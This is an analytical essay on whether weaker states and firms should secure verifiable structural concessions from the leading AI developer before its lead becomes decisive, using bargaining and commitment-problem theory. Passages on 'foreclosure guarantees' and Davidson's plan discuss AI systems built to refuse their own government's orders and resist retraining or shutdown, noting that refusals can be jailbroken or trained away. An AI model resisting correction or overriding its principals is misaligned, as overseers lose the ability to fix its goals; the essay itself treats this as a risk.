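# Demanding structural concessions from AI leaders before their lead becomes decisive

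## The claim, the parties and the terms

Some writers on AI policy advise the countries and companies that trail the leading AI developer to ask for a share of control over its systems now, while the leader still needs their cooperation. They reason that a promise about later conduct binds a strong party only while somebody can punish a breach. If the leader's advantage grows large enough, nobody will be able to punish it, and the others will have to ask as a favour for anything they didn't secure earlier.

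A structural concession is a present, checkable change in who controls something, which leaves the weaker party able to act if the leader later breaks its word. For example, the leader could build its largest data centre so that it runs only with two keys, and give one to an ally. The ally could check the arrangement now and withhold its key if the leader broke its word. If the leader only promises to share the benefits of AI, then even if it means it, the ally can only complain if the promise is broken in ten years, when the leader may need nothing from it. Davidson, in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, proposes a drastic version, in which US data centres carry kill switches and allies could destroy the centres if Washington cut off their access to AI. Milder candidates include weight escrow, where a third party holds a copy of an AI model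 or the keys to it under agreed conditions, and inspection rights, which are standing rights to examine sites, chips and training runs.

### Weights, compute and the chip supply chain

A modern AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Its developer sets the weights by training, which means adjusting them repeatedly until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and models released this way are called "open-weight".

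*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs. A laboratory uses compute to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, and chips in use for one of these purposes are not available for the others.

American companies, Nvidia above all, design the leading AI chips, but making them depends on companies in several other countries. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea are among the few firms that can manufacture advanced chips. They use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, each of which contains more than 100,000 parts, including optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German. JPMorgan estimated that ASML had 94% of the whole lithography market in 2025 and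 close to 100% of the EUV market, according to *欧洲做得出光刻机，为什么做不出与中美抗衡的大模型平台？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Europe, Japan and South Korea also supply measuring equipment, wafers, chemicals and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets out. At each of these steps in the supply chain, a government outside the United States could in principle slow the leader down.

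### The parties

The AI leader is the state or company ahead in building the most capable AI, together with the government that can direct it. At present that means a few American companies and Washington. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation. Events in June 2026 are a good reason to include the government. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced on 12 June that Washington had ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to the two models, and the Commerce Department revoked the order on 30 June. Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time.

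However, AI companies and their governments do not always agree. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after they disagreed over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Segal considers it an open question whether companies or the government should govern AI. Other countries can therefore see a company as part of the leader even when it is a weaker party in dealings with its own government. Davidson expects AI companies to welcome data centres in allied countries partly because a presence abroad gives them more bargaining power with Washington.

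A weaker party is any state, company or institution that is behind the leader but can still harm its interests or withhold something it needs. China is the strongest of these parties and the most likely to become the leader itself. If it did, the argument would apply to Beijing, where, according to Segal, the Communist Party firmly controls the technology companies.

The middle powers are advanced economies other than the United States and China, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), also published by the Foundation for American Innovation, describes them as countries with real institutional and industrial capacity but no ability to develop frontier AI (the most capable current systems). Most writing on early demands focuses on these countries.

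Rival companies, such as a developer in second place, and suppliers of chips or cloud services also belong on the list because they have something to withhold. Regulators do too, when a company needs their approval to sell, merge or build. Access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. Brookings acknowledges this but adds that regulation without any capability of one's own amounts to "dependence management".

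In late 2026 the United States leads, China is some months behind, and everyone else is far behind both. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) counts three American frontier champions against dozens of strong Chinese developers. Estimates of the American lead over China vary with the measure. Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that Chinese models may slip as much as nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's output. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3%, the smallest on record. Both figures could be right, because a few points on a test can represent many months of work. The spending gap is clearer. According to Brookings, five American companies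 will probably spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI, while the European Union's programme of AI "gigafactories" has up to €10 billion in public funding. Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) reports that the EU still lacks the chips, infrastructure and models to compete on equal terms.

### How a lead could become decisive

In most industries a lead erodes as competitors copy the leader. AI may be different because the product can help to build its successor. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI contributes about as much research effort as humans do, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. The burst of progress that might follow is usually called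 an "intelligence explosion".

That would speed things up for everybody, so it does not yet explain why the leader should pull away. Gan's model helps explain this. It measures capability on an index from 0, where AI automates the engineering of AI, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. The pace of progress is research productivity multiplied by the square root of the compute used, so four times the compute gives twice the pace. Productivity rises tenfold between 0 and 1 because better models do better research. At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half and about 3 for the second.

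A rival following the same path exactly six months behind is about 0.06 below the leader when the leader is at 0. When the leader reaches 1, the rival is at roughly 0.29 under the same equations. The delay is still six months, but the gap in capability has grown about twelvefold.

Gan offers these numbers as a scenario, not as measurements, and took several of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the full version of the model, the rival also copies knowledge developed at the frontier, which closes about a tenth of the gap each month and initially accounts for 81% of the rival's progress. A lead that would compound if rivals couldn't copy may therefore compound slowly or not at all when they can. Still, Segal thinks it is at least possible that self-improving systems would widen the gap until middle powers could never close it.

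The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all others and to keep that position. Experts dispute whether this is possible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the worry that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cancel a nuclear deterrent by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and that others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. The case for early demands holds despite a good deal of this doubt, since even a modest chance of being left without recourse is worth insuring against. It would lose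 most of its urgency if one could be confident that the leader will always need other people's machines, markets or goodwill.

Before the lead becomes decisive, the weaker party can still use whatever leverage it has. It has leverage if it can make the leader worse off for refusing a demand and the leader believes it would do so. The Netherlands could do great damage by halting ASML's exports, but the threat would gain nothing if Washington were sure that no Dutch government would dare to carry it out.

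How hard a party dares to push depends largely on its outside option, meaning what it can secure without an agreement. Middle powers have few such options. They could turn to China, which Davidson considers the only sensible alternative because no other country offers frontier AI. They could build their own. Anton Leicht, in an interview with Reed, estimated that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, and thought it probably would not happen. Or they could make do with open-weight models. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, warns that ordinary business decisions can also eliminate outside options. If a factory builds its operations around one American model and cannot switch to another, the supplier can rewrite the terms.

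Leverage can shrink similarly. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, middle powers will lose significant diplomatic leverage if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of their home economies. A weaker party's window of leverage is the period in which it can still obtain a concession that it could not obtain later.

### Who argues for early demands

Treaty scholars have long known this argument as a commitment problem, but its application to AI is recent. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse listed agreements to share power among the measures that are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion begins. They also wanted data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal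 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds a technical reason to act early. Its coalition, led by the United States and China, would limit the scale of AI training, track chips to check compliance, and stop research that endangers those checks. If such research goes ahead first, it may become impossible to verify an agreement.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) concludes that bargains between great powers happen "early, or never". It compares them to insurance, which nobody can buy after the lightning has struck. Both sides can gain by agreeing on a division while neither knows who will come out ahead, but once one of them knows, it is too late to negotiate.

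Davidson, whose plan was online by late May 2026, turns this into advice for middle powers. They should first keep as much economic and military weight as they can, chiefly by securing access to frontier AI, and then use it to insist that superintelligence, when it comes, refuses to help the United States or China crush them. Davidson wants them to start pressing now, for instance by demanding to see the written rules of conduct for powerful AI used by the US government, because the longer they wait "the less leverage they will have". The plan's weak point is that Washington could bind itself permanently only by handing power to AI systems it could never retrain or switch off, which Davidson admits might strike Americans as insane.

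Much of the related writing asks for less than structural concessions. On 6 December, Boekestijn (2026), in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, called for an end to sales of ASML machines to the United States unless Europe gets access to the most advanced American models, with talks in Beijing as the fallback. The leader can withdraw such access, as it did for eighteen days in June, so access is a structural concession only if something other than the leader's goodwill secures it. Others object to the pressure itself. Brookings wants middle powers to build joint capacity but not to use their place in the supply chain as a weapon, arguing that this would invite the confrontation they need to avoid.

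No one has tried the strategy at scale. After the June shutdown, the writer Judith Dada sketched a coalition that would pool Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise as bargaining leverage. *The Future's Not Set*, which recounts the proposal, notes that no one has attempted a true coalition of this kind.

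## Why promises lose force as the lead grows

Suppose Washington promises South Korea permanent access to the best American AI models. In return, South Korea keeps supplying memory chips and gives up any plan to build a rival model. Advocates of early demands would expect this promise to fail, and their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Once the American lead is decisive, Washington will gain by breaking the promise. It will no longer need Korean chips, and access will still cost it something.
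2. South Korea and its friends will by then have no means of punishing the breach.
3. Both governments can see this today.
4. The promise is therefore worth little to South Korea now, and it should ask for something better in exchange for its chips.

The argument holds even if the Americans who sign are sincere, because it concerns what will pay whoever is in office later.

### Time inconsistency

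*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a government that wants to serve its citizens can have good reason to abandon its own best plan.

Patents are one of their examples. A government that wants inventions promises inventors a temporary monopoly. But once an invention exists, the monopoly only keeps its price up, so the best policy is then to allow no patent. Inventors who expect this have less reason to invent. Flood control is another example. A government may want nobody to build on a flood plain and announce that it won't pay for levees there. People build anyway, since they know the government will find it sensible to protect the houses once they are standing.

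This is called time inconsistency, in which the best plan today includes steps that will no longer be best when the time comes to take them. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the choice in each period is the best one available, given past events and assuming later choices are made the same way. Such a policy can turn out worse than a fixed rule because people act on what they expect the government to do. In their main example, a government that picks the best policy period by period ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment.

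Like an inventor relying on a patent, South Korea delivers first and is rewarded later. Patents survive because courts uphold them and because governments want inventors to keep inventing. A country that has helped another gain a decisive lead cannot count on a court to enforce what it was promised, or on the leader still wanting its contributions.

### Shifting power between states

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) analyses a version of this problem for states, which have no court to enforce their agreements. War is destructive, so two states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail is that a state whose power is growing cannot bind its own later conduct. Its neighbour would accept today's terms permanently, and so would the rising state if that prevented a war. But both know that the rising state will be able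 to demand more in a few years and that the neighbour will have to give in. If the neighbour expects its loss of power to be large relative to the damage it would suffer in a war, it does better to fight at once.

In this model, Fearon writes, the neighbour fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Similarly, a middle power's main worry about the United States is that it could end up living at peace on terms it had no part in setting. The distrust doesn't come from bad motives. Fearon assumes that the two states understand each other's aims perfectly and that those aims never change.

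Before 1914, for example, German leaders feared that Russian military power would keep growing. Russia might have liked to promise not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing, because a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy there and Austria would have had to accept it. He claims only that this made Berlin more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

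Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) generalised the result. In his model, two parties share a stream of benefits and cannot commit to later divisions of it. Each can use some form of power to lock in a share, but doing so destroys part of the total, and the share each could lock in changes over time. Powell shows that coups, civil wars and preventive wars all fit this description. For South Korea, locking in a share could mean something much milder than war, such as making its chip exports conditional while the Americans still need them.

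The party that expects to grow stronger has to satisfy the other party now. It can hand over at most everything there is to share in the current period. For later periods, it can credibly promise only what would be left after it had taken everything its power allowed.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI leader and a weaker party divide a prize worth 100 in every period. If the weaker party acts now, each side gets 35 a period from then on, and the conflict destroys the other 30. If it waits, the leader's advantage becomes decisive after one period, and the leader can then take 95 whatever anyone does, leaving the weaker party with 5.

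An even split of 50 each, kept up for good, would suit both of them better than a conflict. The leader would drop it after the first period, however, and the weaker party knows that. The best offer it can believe is all 100 now and 5 in each later period. Whether this beats acting now depends on how long the situation lasts:

| Number of periods | Weaker party's total if it acts now | Its total if it accepts the offer |
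|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 105 |
| 3 | 105 | 110 |
| 4 | 140 | 115 |
| 10 | 350 | 145 |

Over three periods, the weaker party should take the offer. Over four, it should act now, although this is wasteful for both parties. In that case, a conflict leaves the leader with 140, while a deal would leave it with 285. The leader would be willing to give up another 25 from its later gains to cover the shortfall in its offer, but the weaker party has no reason to believe it would keep that promise. The leader could try to borrow the 25 and pay it now, but a lender would have no reason to believe it would repay the loan.

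Powell states the general condition as an inequality. Write M₁ for what the leader can secure by its own power and M₂ for what the weaker party can, B for everything there is to share, and δ for the weight that both give to the next period compared with this one. Bargaining fails when

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is the growth in the leader's power from one period to the next, and the right side is what the two parties would save by avoiding a conflict. With four periods, and later gains counted in full, the left side is 285 − 140 = 145 and the right side is 400 − 280 = 120, so no deal holds. With three periods, the figures are 85 and 90, so a deal is barely possible.

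A payment in advance can therefore settle a short shift in power but not a long one. A generous package of money and data centres today may be fair compensation if the leader's advantage will last only until others catch up, but no such package is big enough if the advantage will last for decades. But a government impatient enough to value each period at less than about two-thirds of the one before would take the 100 no matter how long the situation lasted, which is a reason to be wary of deals signed shortly before an election.

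The alternative is to raise the 5 that the weaker party could secure in each later period. If the leader transferred something now that let the weaker party secure 35 in those periods too, accepting would beat acting now over any number of periods. Fearon similarly argues that a rising state can have an incentive to give away some of the sources of its new strength, since doing so may avoid an attack. In the classical European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and Fearon interprets that custom as an example of such a transfer.

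The example assumes that power shifts in one jump. Powell also discusses a model by Fearon in which each piece of territory a state concedes makes its opponent slightly stronger. As long as each concession changes the odds of winning only a little, the two states never fight. The growing state asks for a bit more each time, always exactly as much as the other will tolerate. This gradual shift may be the more realistic danger for a middle power. If it moves one more ministry or industry onto American models every year, refusing the next step may never be worth the trouble.

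### When a state must build now or lose its price

A weaker party can also win concessions by not building something. In *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War* (*International Interactions*), Spaniel (2015) asks why some states suspend a weapons programme in exchange for concessions and others refuse. If nobody could ever stop the programme by force, a deal is possible, because the state can always resume building and the other side therefore has to keep making concessions.

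The deal fails if the opponent cannot believably threaten an attack today but will be able to later. The state then has a limited time to build, because its opponent will soon be able to stop the programme by threatening war and will no longer have a reason to make concessions. Spaniel applies this to the Soviet bomb of 1949. The United States was too exhausted after the Second World War to threaten a preventive war, but Moscow expected that to change, so it built the weapon.

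South Korea's promise not to build a rival model fits this pattern. Washington has a reason to offer something in return only while South Korea could still build one. Once the Americans could easily prevent that, for instance by cutting off South Korea's supply of chips, the access they had granted in exchange would depend on their goodwill. The comparison is limited because the Soviet Union could build the bomb, while most middle powers have no realistic prospect of building frontier AI alone and would need to bargain with something else.

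### What a decisive lead changes

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's argument to AI. On this view, countries keep treaties largely because, if they broke them, others would shun them and offer them worse terms for trade and military cooperation. A country with a decisive strategic advantage has nothing to fear from that, almost by definition. Delaney thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would be more than 50% likely to gain such an advantage. A reader who had studied the question put the chance below 10%, mainly because reliably defeating a nuclear deterrent is so hard.

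These are personal judgements, and there is no good way to choose between them, but they affect how much a promise is worth. At 10%, the promise to South Korea carries the ordinary penalties for breaking an international promise in nine cases out of ten, while at 50% it depends on American goodwill in about half of cases.

AI policy researchers Patell and Guest (2026) give the most detailed treatment of the problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, they ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) separates such assurances about sovereignty from the more demanding promise to preserve the balance of power. South Korea's worry about access concerns a third promise, but all three face the two difficulties that Patell and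 Guest identify.

One reason promises lose force has been called the power-shift problem. The United States needs allies and trade today, so its current behavior may be a poor guide to how it would act if it needed neither. Penalties also matter less as the leader gets richer. A fine of $100 billion would hurt any government now, but it might be trivial after a few years of growth driven by AI.

The other is the type-shift problem. A leader's willingness to exploit a decisive advantage can change, because elections replace presidents and people who come within reach of great power may start to want things they didn't want before. Models of signalling usually treat this willingness as a fixed "type" that others try to discover. Patell and Guest argue that a rival should hold back only if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is no greater than the harm of a conflict now divided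 by the harm the rival would suffer if the leader turned on it. If the second harm is twenty times the first, a chance above 5% is too much, and one American election can change the chance by more than that.

### Why paying to look trustworthy fails

A leader that means well could try to prove it by doing something expensive. Patell and Guest sort such signals into four kinds, according to when the leader pays and whether its later conduct affects the bill:

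| Signal | When the leader pays | Does breaking its word cost it more? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Yes | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for good conduct | Yes | Assets that a third party holds and returns |

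In their model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to start a conflict. If the rival holds back, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

A numerical example shows why sunk costs don't help. Suppose a conflict would cost each side 50, and exploiting the advantage would be worth 200 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 50 to prevent the conflict. An aggressive leader would accept up to 250, because it would avoid the conflict and also gain the 200. It will therefore match any sunk cost a restrained leader would accept, so the rival can't learn which type it faces. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since a patient aggressor will bear them to get the same gain.

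A public pledge doesn't reveal whether a leader is aggressive, because an aggressive leader makes the same pledge as any other and decides later whether breaking it is worth the damage to its reputation. Patell and Guest find a strange exception, in which an aggressive leader would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it couldn't use.

But a penalty for breaking a promise, unlike a sunk cost, can make even an aggressive leader keep it. In the example, any penalty above 200 would do this, and the rival would not need to know what kind of leader it was facing. An honest leader would lose nothing by accepting such a penalty. A deposit that the leader forfeits if it breaks its promise works the same way, provided the leader cannot take it back by force. The difficulty is making the penalty large enough. A state that no longer needs anyone is unlikely to lose as much as 200 from a damaged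 reputation, and a deposit that looks huge today may not be worth 200 later.

For a weaker party, this means the leader's sincerity matters less than whether a breach would still do the leader more harm than good. Patell and Guest also consider foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that would make a breach impossible.

### How well the premises hold up

A dominant state might still care about its reputation, and an American government might rather be admired than rule the world as a tyrant. Patell and Guest accept that losing its reputation would do such a state some harm, but they doubt that this would be enough to make it keep its promises. Other countries usually punish a breach by refusing to cooperate later, which matters only to a state that still wants their cooperation. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival either, especially if they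 profit from it. Promises to allies are probably somewhat safer, because voters may dislike cheating a friend. Reputation would also matter more if the lead were temporary, since the leader would one day need partners again.

American law might bind the leader where foreigners cannot. The Constitution requires Congress to approve a war, and a president who orders limited force without approval has to report it within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. In practice these limits are loose. The government argued that the 2011 air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities" and that the 2018 strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit notice of a covert operation to eight members of Congress. A 2014 reform bill, which never passed, would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and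 lasted more than a week. As Patell and Guest observe, an attack with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and be over much sooner.

These laws concern the use of force, and a promise of access to AI models has even less protection. In June, an order from Washington was enough to cut off foreign users. Congress could write access into a statute, which would at least make a breach slower and more public. But a later Congress could repeal it, and the foreigners who relied on it would have no vote.

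Another objection is that the leader may have good intentions. Many Americans would sincerely want to share the benefits of AI, and the type-shift problem only partly answers this objection, since characters can also change for the better. But if good intentions are what protect South Korea, a promise adds very little, because a leader that wants to share will do so without one. Delaney hopes that AI will improve lie detection enough to confirm that leaders mean to honour the treaties they sign. This would be useful, but it would not show what their successors will intend.

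Arguably the strongest objection is that the leader may gain very little by breaking the promise.

If AI makes the leader enormously rich, penalties would become trivial to it, but giving South Korea access or a small share of the revenue would also cost it almost nothing.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies bargaining theory to humanity and AI systems, but the structure of its model carries over to states. Once the stronger side needs nothing from the weaker one, the weaker side keeps what it had before only if it can still do damage that is large compared with what the stronger side produces, or if the stronger side cares about it. How much the stronger side must care depends on its appetite. If it always wants more, it must care almost as much about the weaker side as perfect alignment would require. Mohseni also cites Barnett's opposing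 argument that an AI which no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them.

Governments and companies can probably have enough of some things, such as money. A leader with a hundred times today's income might not miss 1% of it, so a promise to share money could become easier to keep as the lead grows. But if South Korea holds a veto over an American system, Washington has less control over that system, however rich both countries become. The argument for early demands is therefore stronger for promises to share control than for promises to share money.

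It's also uncertain whether both sides see the problem coming. Some evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants act as governments and AI companies racing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Even when players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, trust was hard to establish and deception was common. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Players in these games did not rely on the winner's good behaviour. But the findings are the recollections of three facilitators, and a game about an AI race primes people to expect the worst. Several teams also often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so no single leader could ignore the rest.

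Real governments may be slower to notice. Another of Delaney's readers expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, while its military uses develop gradually and out of sight. If so, a weaker party could accept a promise at face value and give up its chips or its own AI programme for too little in return. Unlike in Fearon's model, the bargain would go through, but the weaker party would find out whether the promise was good only when it could no longer ask for anything else.

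## What makes a concession structural

A promise of access protects South Korea for as long as Washington is content to keep it. A structural concession has to go on working after Washington would rather be rid of it. Four tests help to tell them apart:

1. It takes effect now, while the weaker party can still withhold what it gives in exchange.
2. The weaker party can check that it is in place.
3. Reversing it would be slow, costly or visible.
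4. The weaker party will still be able to respond to a breach after the balance of power has shifted.

Suppose an American data centre runs only with two keys, and South Korea holds one. The concession begins only once engineers install the lock, even if ministers have already signed the agreement. South Korean inspectors can check that the site stops without their key. To get around the lock, the Americans would have to rebuild the controls or move the work elsewhere. Either would take time, and somebody might notice.

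Seoul's leverage from threatening to withhold its key depends on how much other compute the leader has at the time. If the site holds a fifth of American compute, stopping it would hurt. If the Americans have since built twenty more like it without locks, the key gives Seoul almost no leverage, even though nobody has broken any agreement. South Korea would therefore do better to ask for a key to a fixed share of American compute than to a particular building.

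Slowness, cost and visibility in undoing a concession protect the weaker party in different ways. Delay gives that party time to act, and cost may stop the leader from trying. Visibility only provides a warning, which is of little use to a party that can no longer act.

Most of what leaders offer their allies is a payment, a licence to use something or a declaration. Each can be valuable, but they do badly on these tests:

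| | Takes effect now? | Can the weaker party check it? | Is it hard to reverse? | Can the weaker party respond later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the money has arrived | Only if the money bought something that gives it leverage |
| Access licence | Yes | Yes, by using it | No, one order can end it | Rarely |
| Declaration | Only as words | It can check the text but not the intention | No, though a reversal may be embarrassing | No |
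| Second key to a data centre | Once engineers fit the lock | Yes, with inspectors on site | Fairly | Yes, while the site still matters |

No later president can take back money that South Korea has already spent, but a payment only leaves South Korea with power after the shift if it goes towards something like data centres of its own rather than a tax cut. Treaties also vary in this way, because a treaty can contain a structural concession or only declarations.

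### Removing the option altogether

South Korea would still have to decide whether to use its key, perhaps while Washington was threatening it. A foreclosure guarantee of the kind Patell and Guest discuss would remove the need for that decision by making a breach extremely difficult or impossible. This is the strongest form of structural concession because the weaker party's safety no longer depends on its willingness to act under threat.

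One version limits what AI systems can do. American developers might, for example, remove their systems' ability to design new kinds of weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Another version leaves these abilities in place but makes the systems refuse to use them against other countries, even when the American government orders it.

Patell and Guest see four difficulties with this. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and users keep finding ways around the refusals. Other countries would also have to confirm that every system they knew about carried the guarantee and that there were no secret ones. Even a genuine guarantee might not last, since anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Finally, a system that does no weapons work might still invent a material or machine that someone else turns into a weapon, and a guarantee broad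 enough to prevent this would also block a lot of useful science.

The remaining difficulty is making the guarantee last through successive generations of AI systems. Because AI systems help to build their successors, each would have to refuse to work on any that lacked the guarantee. Nobody knows how to make behaviour persist in that way, and trying might be dangerous. Developers want to be able to correct an AI system's goals in case they got them wrong, and this guarantee would take that ability away. The same technique could also make bad principles permanent.

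Guarantees about weapons may be more manageable than guarantees about general-purpose AI. An "active shield", an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler, is a weapons system built so that it can fire only in response to an attack. Nuclear weapons already carry locks that prevent unauthorised use, although these restrain rogue officers rather than the state itself. Even an imperfect shield would leave other countries with much less to fear if a first strike would probably fail and a defence would probably succeed. But active shields don't exist yet, and a middle power that needs a concession in the next few years will probably have to settle for something less complete.

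### Why elites gave away the vote

The best-known theory of a structural concession comes from the history of democracy. In the nineteenth century, the rich men who ran Britain and several other European countries extended the vote to poorer people, who then taxed them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich could not calm the poor by promising them money, because the poor would not have trusted them to keep the promise once the danger of revolt had passed. Extending the vote was more credible because it changed who would decide on taxes from then on. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) emphasized this commitment problem when it explained its award of the economics prize to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson.

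In the model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor can revolt in some periods but not in others. A revolt always succeeds and takes everything from the elite, but it also destroys part of the economy. When a revolt threatens, the elite can hand out money for that period or permanently give the poor the vote. If it only hands out money, it will stop as soon as the threat goes away.

Write a for a poor person's income in each period without any transfer, T for the largest transfer the elite can make in one period, q for the chance that a revolt threatens in any later period, and δ again for the weight given to the next period. If the elite pays the maximum whenever it faces a threat and nothing otherwise, the whole future is worth this much to a poor person at the moment of a threat:

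[a + T − δ(1 − q)T] / (1 − δ)

Suppose that a and T are both 10 and δ is 0.9, so the formula comes to 110 + 90q. With the vote, the poor would get the transfer in every period, which is worth 200 in total. A revolt would give them 15 a period, or 150 in total. If revolts threaten in one period out of five, payments are worth only 128, so the poor would rather revolt than rely on them indefinitely. If revolts threaten in three periods out of five, payments are worth 164 and the elite can keep its monopoly on power. The dividing line is a threat of revolt in about 44% of periods.

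So a group that can threaten often is less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, got a welfare state without a real extension of political power, while Britain and France extended the vote. A strong movement could rely on continued transfers because it could threaten again the next year. This suggests that the middle powers with the most durable leverage have the least need for structural concessions. If South Korea could count on Washington needing its memory chips for the next thirty years, it could accept a deal that came up for renewal every year. If a decisive lead reduces the chance of another threat to zero, the formula gives 110, which is the 100 the weaker party would have had anyway plus one transfer of 10.

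Two details of the model also matter for middle powers. First, giving the vote to only some of the poor achieves nothing unless they become the majority of voters, because the elite can otherwise go on setting taxes as it likes. A seat on a committee where the leader can outvote everyone has the same defect. Second, the elite will be tempted to delay giving the poor the vote. If threats arise in one period out of five, poor people who were certain of getting the vote at the next crisis would accept a payment in this one, because the payment and the later vote are together worth about 174 to them. But the elite could make the same offer again at the next crisis. Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected their main proposition, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on that correction, takes the analysis further, so the exact dividing line is less important than the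 reasoning behind it.

### How well the theory fits the history

Britain's reforms of 1867 and 1884 seem to fit this pattern well. Riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 preceded the Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and the 1884 Act doubled it. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927. The Act of 1832 is a more doubtful case. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread the prime minister, Earl Grey, when they use his statements as evidence of a fear of rebellion.

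Tests on larger sets of cases give mixed results. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined whether rulers had chosen democratisation in 316 episodes since 1800. Depending on how democratisation is defined, 22–39% of cases fitted at least one of several theories of deliberate choice, including the commitment theory. In 67–85%, rulers who wanted to keep power made mistakes that contributed to their losing it. Augusto Pinochet in Chile, for instance, overestimated his popularity and called a vote that he lost. Treisman also reports a study of 16 Western countries that found clear evidence of a fear of revolution in two and ambiguous evidence in three more. Other researchers, including one who examined 348 extensions of the vote, found that such extensions became more frequent after unrest.

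Treisman makes no general causal claim and relies on his own judgement of what counts as a mistake. Still, if he is roughly right, powerful groups have seldom knowingly bargained away their power. A weaker party might gain as much by having a demand ready when the leader makes a mistake as by perfecting a threat.

Another objection is that the vote can be taken back. The original model assumes it can't be, because people are hard to exclude once they vote and have parties. But France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup the year after. Argentina's universal male suffrage took effect in 1912, and coups overthrew its democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

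*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) therefore adds coups to the model. The elite is most likely to take power back in very unequal countries, where democracy costs the rich a lot because the poor majority votes for high taxes. The poor can promise moderate taxes to prevent a coup, but the elite has no more reason to believe this promise than the poor had to believe the elite's. Giving the poor land or education may help, because it is harder to reverse and reduces later demands for redistribution. But a radical reform that the elite anticipates can provoke the coup it was meant to prevent, as may have happened in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973.

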